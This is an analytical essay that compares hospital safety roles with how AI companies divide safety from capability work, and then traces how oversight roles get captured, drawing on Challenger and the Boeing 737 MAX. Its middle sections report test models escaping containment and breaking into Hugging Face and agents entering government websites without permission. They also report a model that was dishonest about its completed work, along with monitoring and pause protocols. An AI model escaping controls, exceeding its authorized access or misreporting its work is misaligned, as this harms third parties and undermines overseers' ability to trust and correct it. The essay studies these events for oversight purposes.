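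Pharmacists on rounds both check prescriptions and talk to doctors. *A new approach on assessing clinical pharmacists' impact on prescribing errors* helps to separate the effects of the two. In a surgical intensive care unit, staff made about 14 errors for every 100 medications before the pharmacist became involved. The figure fell to 5.1 when the pharmacist reviewed prescriptions, and to 3.3 when the pharmacist also joined rounds. Most of the improvement came from checking, although rounds removed more than a third of the remaining errors. The rounds may have contributed less than that, because errors were already falling during the review period as the staff learned.

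Doctors also seem more likely to take advice given in person. At a Taiwanese hospital described in *The effectiveness of intravenous (IV) to oral (PO) antibiotic switch (IVOS) interventions*, doctors accepted 89 percent of pharmacists' recommendations when the two discussed them face to face, up from 65 percent when the recommendations were written.

Some hospitals also use link nurses, ward nurses who promote infection control among their colleagues, much as security champions promote security. The evidence for them is weaker. *Infection control link nurses in acute care hospitals* collects studies in which wards with link nurses followed infection control standards more closely in one hospital, and hand hygiene compliance rose from 50 to 83 percent in another. At a Japanese university hospital, the monthly rate of MRSA, a bacterium that resists common antibiotics, fell from 6.3 to 5.0 percent.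 But many of the studies had no control group, and the Japanese hospital may have started the scheme after an unusually bad period, in which case the rate might have fallen anyway.

### The safety officers who carried the waste

A doctor usually wants a pharmacist's help because it benefits the patient. University scientists have less reason to welcome safety officers, whose rules slow their experiments. *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance* (Huising and Silbey, 2015) attributes laboratories' resistance to regulation partly to professors' status and to how hard it is for outsiders to understand the work. Capability researchers also have higher status than safety staff, and their work is hard for safety staff to understand.

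Huising (2015), in *To Hive or to Hold*, compared two groups of safety officers at an American university given the pseudonym Eastern. Health physicists oversaw radioactive materials, and biosafety officers oversaw biological ones, such as viruses and toxins. The two groups had similar qualifications and the same legal backing, and they dealt with the same scientists in 71 laboratories. Huising shadowed both groups five days a week for four months, then returned several days a month for almost two years.

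The biosafety officers concentrated on expert work. They reviewed research plans, read the laboratories' publications, and visited once a year to inspect and train. Contractors and laboratory staff handled the waste. The health physicists, some of whom had doctorates, did expert work too, but they also collected waste, delivered supplies, and tested floors and sinks for contamination. These routine tasks took them into each laboratory two or three times a month.

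This menial work taught the health physicists how people really behaved in the laboratory. One who had worked at Eastern for 40 years visited more often when a team seemed tense, because people close to a discovery or a publication make mistakes. The biosafety officers knew the science but not the daily routine. When a student asked a biosafety officer where to throw away a needle contaminated with both blood and radioactive material, the officer gave the wrong answer.

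The work also let the health physicists do favors. When construction forced a demanding professor into a smaller space, they lent him their own laboratory and moved his refrigerators for him. He later told them things about his department that they could not have learned from an inspection.

Frequent visits changed how health physicists enforced rules. A health physicist who found a contaminated needle in the wrong bin listened to the researcher's complaints about poor training, told her to correct the mistake, and arranged for the whole laboratory to be retrained within a week. The biosafety officers found similar mistakes at annual inspections and issued formal reprimands, which angered researchers who didn't know the rules.

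After federal inspectors criticized Eastern in 1999 for having no clear system for managing safety, the university hired managers who could hear researchers' complaints. Researchers settled all seven of their complaints about the health physicists within the laboratory, but 11 of their 13 complaints about the biosafety officers reached the managers. Both groups, for example, required researchers to keep laboratory doors closed, which annoyed people who went in and out all day with their hands full. The health physicists listened, sympathized, and came back to check. The biosafety officers learned of the anger only when the university's compliance coordinators asked which law required closed doors. No law did, and the university dropped the biosafety officers' rule.

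Managers then made the biosafety officers write down their procedures so that academic departments could take over much of the oversight. They also gave the health physicists the job of dealing with biological needles and broken glass, along with extra staff and money. Huising concludes that the health physicists had "relational authority", the ability to get people to comply voluntarily. Both groups had formal authority, so it can't explain the difference.

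An AI safety specialist could do similar work by repairing a capability team's broken test software or taking some of its night shifts. The specialist would then have a reason to spend time with the team and would see which rules the engineers quietly ignore.

However, Huising's study doesn't show that the health physicists made anyone safer. Before the new system, the university's records showed no difference in accidents between the two groups. Researchers argued that opening a door while carrying chemicals could cause a spill, and the study doesn't establish whether they were right. The health physicists' good relations would have protected a rule whether or not it was a good one. *Rank Has Its Privileges* (Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey, 2023) found little evidence on whether laboratory inspection systems work.

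Solving problems quietly has another drawback. One health physicist explained that a problem fixed on the spot left no record and nobody outside the laboratory knew about it. That preserves trust, but if ten laboratories make the same mistake, managers may never learn that the training is at fault. An AI company that copied the health physicists would need its embedded staff to record problems, perhaps without naming the engineers responsible.

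Go-betweens can be useful without bringing groups closer together. Kellogg (2014), in *Brokerage Professions and Implementing Reform in an Age of Experts*, compared two community health centers carrying out a reform connected to the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law. Professionals avoided new tasks that lay outside their expertise, clashed with their idea of their job, or seemed beneath them. Lower-status workers could make the reform succeed by taking on these tasks and acting as go-betweens.

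Kellogg found that when tasks didn't fit any profession's usual work, go-betweens did better by shielding the professions from one another than by connecting them. This is almost the reverse of Carlile's advice to transfer, translate and transform knowledge. In an AI company, a program manager could shield engineers by filling in a safety questionnaire from the capability team's existing records, leaving them only to correct it. The company would get its answers with less resentment, but the engineers would learn little about why the questions matter. Kellogg's comparison of two health centers can't establish when that trade-off is worthwhile.

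### Michigan, England and the meaning of an infection

A program in Michigan gave hospital staff a shared measure and a small amount of stop authority. It dealt with central venous catheters, tubes that carry drugs into a large vein and can let bacteria into the blood. About 100 intensive care units adopted five precautions, including washing hands and cleaning the patient's skin with a strong disinfectant. Staff followed a checklist and, except in an emergency, could stop a doctor who skipped a step. Pronovost and colleagues (2006) reported that infections fell from an average of 7.7 per 1,000 catheter days to 1.4 within 18 months. (A catheter day is one patient with a catheter for one day.)

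England tried to repeat this success with a program called Matching Michigan. According to *Explaining Matching Michigan*, an ethnographic study of the program, many people thought that English hospitals had already solved the problem. An organizer asked one of these doubters for the infection rate, and the doubter didn't know it. The doubters were partly right, since the first group of adult units started at 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter days, less than half of Michigan's rate.

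Bion and colleagues (2013) found that the rate in English adult units fell to about 1.5, matching Michigan's. But it was already falling before the units were trained, and it fell no faster afterward. The program may have added little, since English hospitals had been under national pressure to reduce infections for years. Or it may have helped before training began, if units became more careful once they knew they would have to count infections. The figures fit both explanations. Michigan's study had no control group, so some of its improvement might have happened anyway.

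The English units also responded very differently from one another. *Explaining Matching Michigan* attributes much of this variation to their infection rates, how they measured those rates, their past experience and their local leaders. The organizers had expected high rates to motivate units to change, but units that found their rates were low had less reason to do so.

The measure was less reliable than it looked. Researchers spent about 910 hours in 19 of the English units and interviewed 98 staff, according to *A qualitative study of speaking out about patient safety concerns*. Dixon-Woods and colleagues (2012) used research from 17 units to examine how staff produced the numbers they reported. They found that units differed in which patients they included, when they sent blood for testing, how their laboratories tested it, and how they decided whether a catheter had caused an infection.

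Such choices can greatly change the result. Suppose two units each have ten infections. One tests the blood of every patient with a fever and finds all ten, while the other tests only patients who seem very ill and finds six. The second unit reports 40 percent fewer infections, although its patients are no safer. Studies of pharmacists have a similar problem. The surgical unit with 14 errors per 100 medications recorded about ten times as many errors per patient day as the Dutch unit, and its researchers suggest definitions and counting methods may explain the gap.

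Most of the variation among the English units arose because busy people applied a vague definition in whatever way suited their unit's routines. Dixon-Woods and colleagues found little sign of cheating, even though the program judged the units by numbers they reported themselves. The infection rate was a boundary object that each unit interpreted in its own way, although the program needed it to mean the same thing everywhere.

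Two honest, independent testers could reach different results if one spends a day trying to get dangerous help from a model and the other spends a month. This complicates the case for taking threshold decisions away from launch teams. To compare results, a company would also have to standardize how hard testers try, which version of the model they use, and what they count as success.

### England's guardians lose their national office

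Many dangers go uncounted because nobody reports them. England's National Health Service (NHS) therefore requires its hospitals to have Freedom to Speak Up Guardians, who listen to staff concerns in confidence and press the organization to respond. At one ambulance service, a staff member gave a full account of a sexual assault only to the guardian, because they trusted the guardian's independence.

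The scheme grew quickly. According to the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report* (2026), there were about 200 guardians in 2017 and 1,519 by March 2026, across 820 organizations. The cases they handled rose from 7,087 in 2017/18 to 38,158 in 2024/25. Cases may have risen because staff trusted the guardians more, because working conditions were getting worse, or because there were more guardians to approach. Only 17 percent of cases between April and September 2025 involved patient safety. The largest group, at 42 percent, concerned colleagues' attitudes and behavior.

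Having someone to tell doesn't guarantee that anything will change. In the 2025 NHS staff survey, 71 percent of staff felt safe raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, but only 55 percent were confident that their organization would address them. The overall score for speaking up was the lowest in five years.

Many guardians also lacked time and support. The national office took 184 support calls from guardians in its last full year. Of these, 37 percent were about difficulties with the role, often too little protected time or weak backing from leaders. In the office's 2025 survey, *Nine out of ten guardians would recommend role to others*, guardians described inadequate funding and workspace, and wanted stronger authority to challenge poor practice. Gowpen's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* (2026), based on a separate survey of guardians' wellbeing, found that guardians got less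 support than they were supposed to. The guardians in these sources chose to call or respond, so they may not be typical.

In July 2025 a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended giving the national office's responsibilities to hospitals and other providers and moving its remaining national work to NHS England, which runs the health service. The office closed on June 30, 2026. Local guardians remain because the NHS's standard contract for 2026/27 still requires them. NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* sets out who does the work now.

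| Task | Before the closure | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling staff who their guardian is | Public national register | Each organization's website |
| Advising guardians in confidence | National office | NHS England staff |
| Submitting case figures | Guardians | The organizations that employ them |
| Reviewing why staff stay silent | National office | No separate reviews |
| Providing counseling for guardians | National program | Employers, from 2027 |

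NHS England has also paused national data collection from general practices and independent providers for 2026/27. To explain some of the changes, it said many people it consulted thought the national office's reviews had not had their intended effect, and some thought NHS England would bring more authority to the work. Others worried that guardians would hesitate to ask a regulator for help.

The Health Service Journal reported in April 2026 that experts had warned of a "chilling effect" on staff. Patient Safety Learning, a charity, objected that the new system would rely mainly on inspections, which are too infrequent to catch a bad culture early. There has been little time to test either prediction.

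A guardian who challenges a hospital's leaders is challenging their own employer, and the national office gave guardians somewhere else to turn. A similar person at an AI company would face the same difficulty unless they could also go to the board or someone outside the company. Public support can help keep an independent office open. In October 2026 the government dropped its plan to abolish Healthwatch England, which represents NHS patients, after MPs from several parties protested, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Yvette Cooper drops plans to abolish Healthwatch after outcry* (2026). Few outsiders, however, would notice if an AI company closed a similar internal office.

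### What an AI company could copy

The pharmacist studies give AI companies a reason to include safety staff in the meetings where capability teams plan training runs, as well as in the final review. A developer could test this cheaply by giving half of its teams safety advice in writing and the other half the same advice in person for a few months, then comparing how much of it each half followed. It should still check the models, since most of the improvement in the surgical unit came from reviewing prescriptions.

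A company could also copy Michigan's small-scale stop authority. An engineer who sees that a colleague has skipped a required check could hold up that step until the check is done. This would probably cause little conflict, because it delays work by an hour or two and applies a rule that everyone has already accepted.

The doctors' 99 percent acceptance rate is a poor guide to how capability teams would respond to safety advice on bigger decisions, such as delaying a release, because a doctor who accepts a pharmacist's advice to prescribe a lower dose loses almost nothing and already wants the patient to recover. SENIC's ratio of nurses to beds can't be applied to AI organizations either, because nobody has measured how many safety staff a given number of capability researchers needs.

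The biggest difference is that hospitals can count infections and deaths. An intensive care unit with ten catheters in use every day has 3,650 catheter days a year, so at England's starting rate it would have 13 or 14 infections. Ten such units would have about 135, enough for their managers to notice within months if the number halved. An AI developer may know of no weapons attacks involving its models in a year, whether its safety team was strong or weak, so it can't tell from this whether the team made a difference.

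An AI developer can count indirect measures of safety, such as how often testers get past a classifier or how many safety findings change a training plan. These resemble a hospital's records of hand washing more than its records of infections, because the company has to assume that improving them prevents harm. But some harms from AI are common enough to count directly. A company could compare how much fraud its models assist in products with and without embedded safety staff, using the same definition of fraud. Less fraud in the products with embedded staff would support embedding for that kind of harm, but it wouldn't show that the same staff could prevent a rare catastrophe.

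## How do AI companies divide safety work from capability work?

AI companies have to decide whether safety staff who work alongside capability teams should report to the leaders of those teams or to separate managers. In July 2026, OpenAI chose to have them report to the capability teams' leaders. Over the next three months, the merged organization paused training at least twice and dropped a planned release.

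### Who tests, advises and decides

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The framework sets two levels of danger, High and Critical. OpenAI can't release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

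Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* (April 2025) reports that the framework doesn't name the advisory group's members. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter that Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at the company for five years, was chairing the group and deciding which safeguards were necessary. The leadership rotates every year, so someone else may hold the post now. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair the board committee and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was no longer a member. These changes made the committee somewhat more independent of management, but it oversees decisions that management has made.

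Anthropic's responsible scaling officer and chief executive jointly approve risk reports. OpenAI's framework does not give its head of safety that kind of formal role in the decision.

Google's technical reports on its Gemini models describe a division that none of the other companies makes as clearly. Developers test a model as they improve it, while people outside the development team run separate "assurance evaluations" to inform the release decision. The assurance staff keep their test questions from the developers and pass back only general findings, so the developers can't train the model to pass. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its February 2025 version, has bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council approve the plan for any model that reaches a warning threshold. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.)

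Microsoft and Meta published their frameworks in the same month. Under Microsoft's framework, the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision after receiving the test results and a recommendation. Under Meta's, research and product teams and other reviewers consider the risk that remains after safeguards. A "leadership team" then asks for more tests, requires more safeguards or approves the model. Microsoft, Meta and Google DeepMind may have changed their procedures since then.

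| Company | Who runs the tests | Who advises | Who decides on release | To whom the safety leader reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff under the head of safety systems | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | Vice president of research and safety |
| Anthropic | Internal experts | Colleagues who review the risk report | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Not stated |
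| Google DeepMind | Developers, plus a separate assurance group | Safety councils | Councils approve the response plan; final decision-maker not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft | Not stated | Staff who prepare the recommendation | Executive officers or their delegates | Not stated |
| Meta | Not stated | Research, product and other reviewers | Leadership team; members not named | Not stated |

"Not stated" in the table means that the company's safety framework doesn't include this information. The last column is nearly empty because the frameworks describe committees and approvals in much more detail than the chain of command. Even OpenAI's entry comes from press reports about a staff memo. But the chain of command determines who sets a safety leader's budget, pay and priorities between launches, when no committee is meeting.

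At other companies, as at Anthropic, the decision-makers are mostly senior executives who are not on the launch team but are still responsible for the company's commercial results.

### The Preparedness team's changing leaders

OpenAI created its Preparedness team in late 2023 to assess catastrophic risks, such as a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Its first head was Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Mądry to research on AI reasoning without announcing it. Days later, US senators wrote to OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, about safety at the company. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had been the only person in a safety role there "who was empowered at all".

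Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over OpenAI's preparedness work, while Tejal Patwardhan managed it day to day. In April 2025, Candela disclosed on LinkedIn that he had left the post three weeks earlier to become an "intern" on a team building healthcare applications. He wanted to return to writing code after years in management. OpenAI's spokesperson said that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that the company had placed all preparedness governance under the Safety Advisory Group.

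OpenAI advertised for a new head about eight months later and filled the post in early 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

Both Mądry and Candela moved from judging models to improving or applying them. Such moves can help safety, because a reasoning researcher who once ran tests for dangerous capabilities knows what assessors need to see. Colleagues may also ask that person for advice, as engineers did with the gatekeepers in Allen's laboratories. But the Preparedness team had to start again with a leader who might have less standing among capability researchers.

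When OpenAI set up its board's safety committee in May 2024, five technical leaders sat on it. By the following April, only two of them, the head of security and the chief scientist, still had similar jobs at the company. OpenAI has also dissolved other safety groups, including the Superalignment and Mission Alignment teams, according to Gizmodo. A former employee told Obsolete that they didn't know what the company had promised on safety, whether it had kept the promise, or who was working on it.

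### One executive for research and safety

In March 2026, Altman told staff that he was giving up direct oversight of the safety and security teams. The Information reported that he wanted to concentrate on supply chains, raising capital and building data centers.

The larger change came in July, when Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and head of alignment, whose new title would be vice president of research and safety. The same week, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff that he was leaving (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, Wired). Heidecke had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and taken over safety systems in 2024. That job covered alignment (making models behave as people intend) and the tests for dangerous capabilities. His departure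 followed the reorganization, but that doesn't establish that the reorganization caused it.

Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. According to Stan, this was the second time in less than two years that the company had put its safety organization under a research leader. The safety teams had reported directly to the chief executive until March, but by July Jain reported to him through at least two executives, Glaese and Chen.

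The most serious accident so far in OpenAI's own testing happened the same month. Models being tested escaped their closed environment, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and another was an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated, according to Fortune (2026).

The dispute over the Preparedness team began on August 17, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut it down at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nobody appeared to have lost a job and that the company described the change as streamlining before its public share offering.

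OpenAI replied the next day that it had not disbanded the team. A spokesperson said the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin noted that OpenAI had not previously named the executive in charge, but acknowledged that The Next Web, which published the article, should have asked the company for comment first.

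Both accounts omit that in April 2025, sixteen months before the argument, OpenAI had already described preparedness as work shared among several teams. So either the July change was smaller than "disbanded" implies, or the company had regrouped the work under the head of preparedness it hired in 2026 and then dispersed it again. OpenAI's quoted reply did not mention that post, although it would have been the obvious evidence that a team still existed.

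### Should safety staff work inside development?

Chen defended the merger by saying that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. In the memo, which Wired quoted, he explained that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that the time between releases had shrunk. Suppose a company releases a model every six weeks and a separate safety review takes three. The reviewers would spend half of each cycle examining a model that the developers had largely finished, and most of their suggestions would have to wait for the next model.

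Some safety problems also have to be addressed during training, because training creates them. Developers use reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts at tasks and makes high-scoring behavior more common. If the scoring rewards a model for saying it finished a task when it didn't, the model learns to lie about its work. A reviewer can detect the lying after training, but someone has to change the scoring to prevent it. OpenAI has since applied its alignment methods at more stages of training, including by improving the models that produce the scores.

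The Hugging Face incident supports this side of the argument. OpenAI tested its safeguards against a reconstruction of the break-in and concluded that the protections then on its public products would have prevented it. It had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training and test run in which models used tools. A reviewer who only approved releases would have had no reason to look at those runs, but a safety researcher working with the people who ran them might have asked why the models lacked protections that customers' versions had.

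The objections concern knowledge and independence. Constantin argues that "no single team now holds the whole picture". Suppose the head of biological risk finds that a model helps modestly with laboratory work, and the head of cyber risk finds that it is fairly good at breaking into computers. Neither result crosses a threshold. But someone could use the model to steal a laboratory's unpublished methods and then ask it to explain them, and this combined danger might not appear in either report.

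This objection is weaker if Jain or the Safety Advisory Group puts the findings together. All the risk leaders report to Jain, and the advisory group exists to take a company-wide view. OpenAI hasn't said in its public statements on the dispute whether either has the staff to test combinations, and not just read separate reports.

Independence is harder to restore. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, an article in a little-known newsletter, notes that Glaese reports to Chen. Chen is responsible for how fast research advances, so the person who hears the case for a delay also bears many of its consequences. Two executives would once have taken a disagreement between safety and research to the chief executive, but it may now end inside Chen's department. That could help when the disagreement is about a training method, which Chen understands better than Altman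 would, but it is a disadvantage when Chen would prefer to keep the problem inside the department.

Those who want safety staff inside development teams and those who want them kept separate are partly talking about different work. Choosing how to score a model's answers is best done with the developers, since safety researchers can't influence a choice made without them. Judging whether the model is safe enough to release doesn't require working so closely with developers, and doing so may distort the judgment. Google's separate assurance tests show that a company can put some safety staff inside development and keep others out. OpenAI's merger put both kinds of work under one executive, although the Safety Advisory Group still draws its members from across the company.

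### Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI's first big decision under the new arrangement concerned the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. On the night of August 6, the company concluded from several days of tests and from experts' assessments that it could not rule out that the model had Critical cybersecurity abilities. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

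OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. The decision depended on whether a test has to prove a danger or merely fail to rule it out, the same question that divided the launch engineer and the safety researcher in the earlier weapons test example. OpenAI chose the second, more cautious standard before it had finished testing. The framework made this easier because it already required safeguards during development for a Critical model, so nobody had to decide how to respond after seeing the result.

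Some training and tests of Astra met the new rules and continued during the pause, but many others were still waiting on August 18. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first, although capability work usually gets priority when safety and capability researchers compete for computing power.

Astra came out on September 3, first for a limited set of organizations and then for paying customers. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. By its release, OpenAI had trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably, added monitoring that could stop unauthorized activity, and restricted the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The length of the delay is unclear because OpenAI's August statement gave no earlier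 release date, but the test result changed what most customers could use.

### Pauses in training

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a separate statement from August 18, disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Staff used the time to strengthen the research environments, attack them to find weaknesses, and monitor more of the training. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. It cited the Hugging Face incident and the early results on Astra as its reasons.

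OpenAI's new automated monitors alert the safety, security and research teams when they detect that a model has probably broken through an important security barrier. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under this rule, work stops unless someone shows that it is safe to continue, whereas the program manager in the weapons example had to persuade a launch team to accept a delay. The capability researchers therefore have as much reason as anyone to investigate quickly. Like the Michigan hospital staff's authority to stop a doctor who skipped a step, this arrangement applies an agreed rule to one piece of work. OpenAI aims to send alerts within 30 minutes of the monitors noticing a problem, and a suspicious run could continue for about an hour before people stopped it. It is unclear from the statement who has the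 last word if the research team calls the alert false and the safety team disagrees.

Monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run it. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for investigating the Hugging Face break-in alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

Anthropic made similar decisions. It stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after three incidents that it disclosed in July, briefly stopped its own tests, and suspended the riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that in one incident, the company's model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. Staff had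 accidentally given Anthropic's models internet access, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), so the models had not broken out of a closed environment. While safety tests are stopped, a company learns less about a new model's dangers.

OpenAI paused again in late September, after disclosing that AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, had gone beyond their instructions and in some cases entered government websites without permission. The company stopped training its most advanced models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

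### The release that OpenAI dropped

The clearest case of safety findings stopping a launch came on September 28. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had abandoned the release after researchers raised concerns during internal testing, and would instead work on the safety of later, more capable models. The Associated Press called the decision a delay, which would leave open a later release of the same model.

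Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also worse about continuing tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, and Jain told the Associated Press that OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against unauthorized behavior. She said the version "didn't quite meet the bar" but did not give the score it needed.

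Comparing the model with its predecessor probably made agreement easier. OpenAI had reported weeks earlier that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope. After publishing that as an achievement, the company could not easily dismiss a worse result on the same kind of test. Safety and capability staff only had to agree that the new model was more dishonest than the previous one, not on how much dishonesty is dangerous. The method works as long as the previous model was safe enough to serve as a standard.

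It is much less clear who made the decision. OpenAI's two August statements use "we" throughout and name no one. Jain explained the decision publicly in September, but that doesn't establish that she made it. Under the framework, she could have contributed to a Safety Advisory Group recommendation that the company's leadership then accepted. Chen or Altman could also have decided first and asked her to explain the decision. The first account would imply much more influence for safety staff than the second.

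### What the 2026 cases say about the merger

Jain's staff were inside Glaese's organization when they tested GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI still gave up the release. This counts against the strongest version of the independence objection, which is that safety findings cannot stop a launch when safety is part of the research organization.

But OpenAI was under unusual pressure to be careful. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement, technology companies faced demands to account for the abuse of their models, and Altman had publicly called for the industry to slow down. The frontier developers had all signed a letter supporting a slower pace, so a competitor was less likely to take advantage of a pause. OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, so customers still had a recent model after it dropped the update. A safety team might get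 a different answer when the company has no other recent model to offer.

Researchers and safety staff also shared interests in all of these cases. A model that breaks out of its test environment endangers the research team's own computers. A coding agent that misreports its work, or tries to use tools the user never approved, is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one, and customers would complain to the people who sell it. The two groups' interests overlap less when a model can help make a biological weapon, because almost no customer would notice the flaw and removing it might make the model less useful to legitimate scientists. None of the 2026 pauses was based on such a finding.

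Public cases are a biased sample. Companies have more reason to announce a pause that makes them look responsible than a warning they overruled. Outsiders also rarely see when embedding safety researchers in capability teams works. If a safety researcher persuades a capability team to change how it scores a model's answers, the change may prevent a bad test result months later, leaving nothing to report.

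## How do boundary roles come to serve the side they are meant to check?

OpenAI's canceled release shows that safety staff inside a research organization can still deliver an unwelcome finding. Outsiders would find it harder to notice a safety team that had stopped delivering such findings because it had come to serve the people it was meant to check. Such capture doesn't require bribery or even bad faith. Research on spaceflight, aviation and banking suggests four ways it can happen. Safety staff may rely on the group they check for information, depend on it for pay and promotion, or gradually adopt its outlook. The company may also treat having safety staff as proof that it has the risk under control.

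### Depending on the engineers for facts

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings that were supposed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident heard many hours of testimony and was surprised that nobody mentioned NASA's safety staff. The evening before the launch, managers and engineers held a teleconference about the effect of cold on the O-rings, and no one thought to invite a safety representative. The commission also found that safety offices at two NASA centers worked under the organizations they were meant to check.

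In 1990 the sociologist Diane Vaughan analyzed why the bodies responsible for safety at NASA had missed the flaws behind the Challenger accident. NASA had its own safety units and an outside advisory panel created by Congress. The panel was more independent, but NASA and its contractors ran their own affairs, which made it hard for the panel to discover and investigate hazards. The internal units were closer to the work but depended on NASA's managers for information, staff and money.

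People in boundary roles can depend on a group for information without being captured by it. The health physicists in Huising's study relied on scientists to tell them what went on in the laboratory, and still made them correct their mistakes. The danger is that safety staff will soften their findings so that people keep talking to them. At an AI company, for example, a tester may need a capability researcher to explain which saved version of a model is the strongest and how to get its best performance. If a harsh report last month made the researcher slow to reply, the tester has a reason to write a gentler one this month. A tester who resists that temptation may still test a weaker version without the researcher's help, and unknowingly understate the danger.

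### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can't check every part of a new airliner itself, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve work on its behalf. These delegates are supposed to represent the FAA's interests, but the manufacturer pays them.

Boeing surveyed its FAA delegates in November 2016, while it was seeking approval for the 737 MAX, and more than 520 took part. According to the House Transportation Committee's final report on the aircraft, 39 percent of those who responded believed they had experienced undue pressure, and 80 percent of that group had experienced it more than once. They mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of serving as both the FAA's delegate and Boeing's technical expert.

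Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that 97 percent of the employees surveyed understood how to report undue pressure. But an engineer who knows the procedure may still worry that a complaint would hurt their next pay review.

The survey measured what delegates perceived, and no comparable figures exist for Boeing engineers who weren't delegates. It also covered several airliners, as BloombergQuint reported, so it can't show how much pressure affected the 737 MAX in particular.

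Two of those aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. At least one delegate had asked during development whether repeated activations would be dangerous, but Boeing's engineers and test pilots decided that they would be no more dangerous than a single one. On the first of the two flights, MCAS activated more than 20 times. The failure was therefore in how Boeing answered the delegate's question.

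The FAA also depended on Boeing for information. Boeing wrote in documents from 2015 onward that the result would be catastrophic if a pilot took more than 10 seconds to react, and it could find no record of having shared them with the FAA. Cutting delegates' financial ties to Boeing wouldn't have fixed everything. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020), the committee found that FAA managers, whom Boeing didn't pay, had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging.

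The FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible undue pressure in June 2019 and March 2020, according to Claims Journal's *Lawmakers Probing Boeing 737 Max Seek Safety Agency's Employee Survey Records* (2020). In December 2020 Congress made it illegal for a manufacturer's supervisors to interfere with delegates and required the FAA to approve each new delegate. Interference under the law includes giving delegates other duties that conflict with their work for the FAA.

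These reforms only partly helped. An expert panel ordered by Congress reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganization had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that the company could still retaliate through delegates' salaries and furlough ranking. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million against Boeing, partly because an employee had pressed a delegate to approve a 737 MAX that the delegate had found didn't meet the standards. The employee wanted to meet the delivery schedule, but the delegate resisted.

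Staff who weren't delegates also faced pressure. In a May 2024 survey of about 2,100 Boeing workers, fewer than half of frontline manufacturing staff said that schedule pressure had not lowered their team's standards, according to Gulf News' *May survey results were released in a memo ahead of a hearing*.

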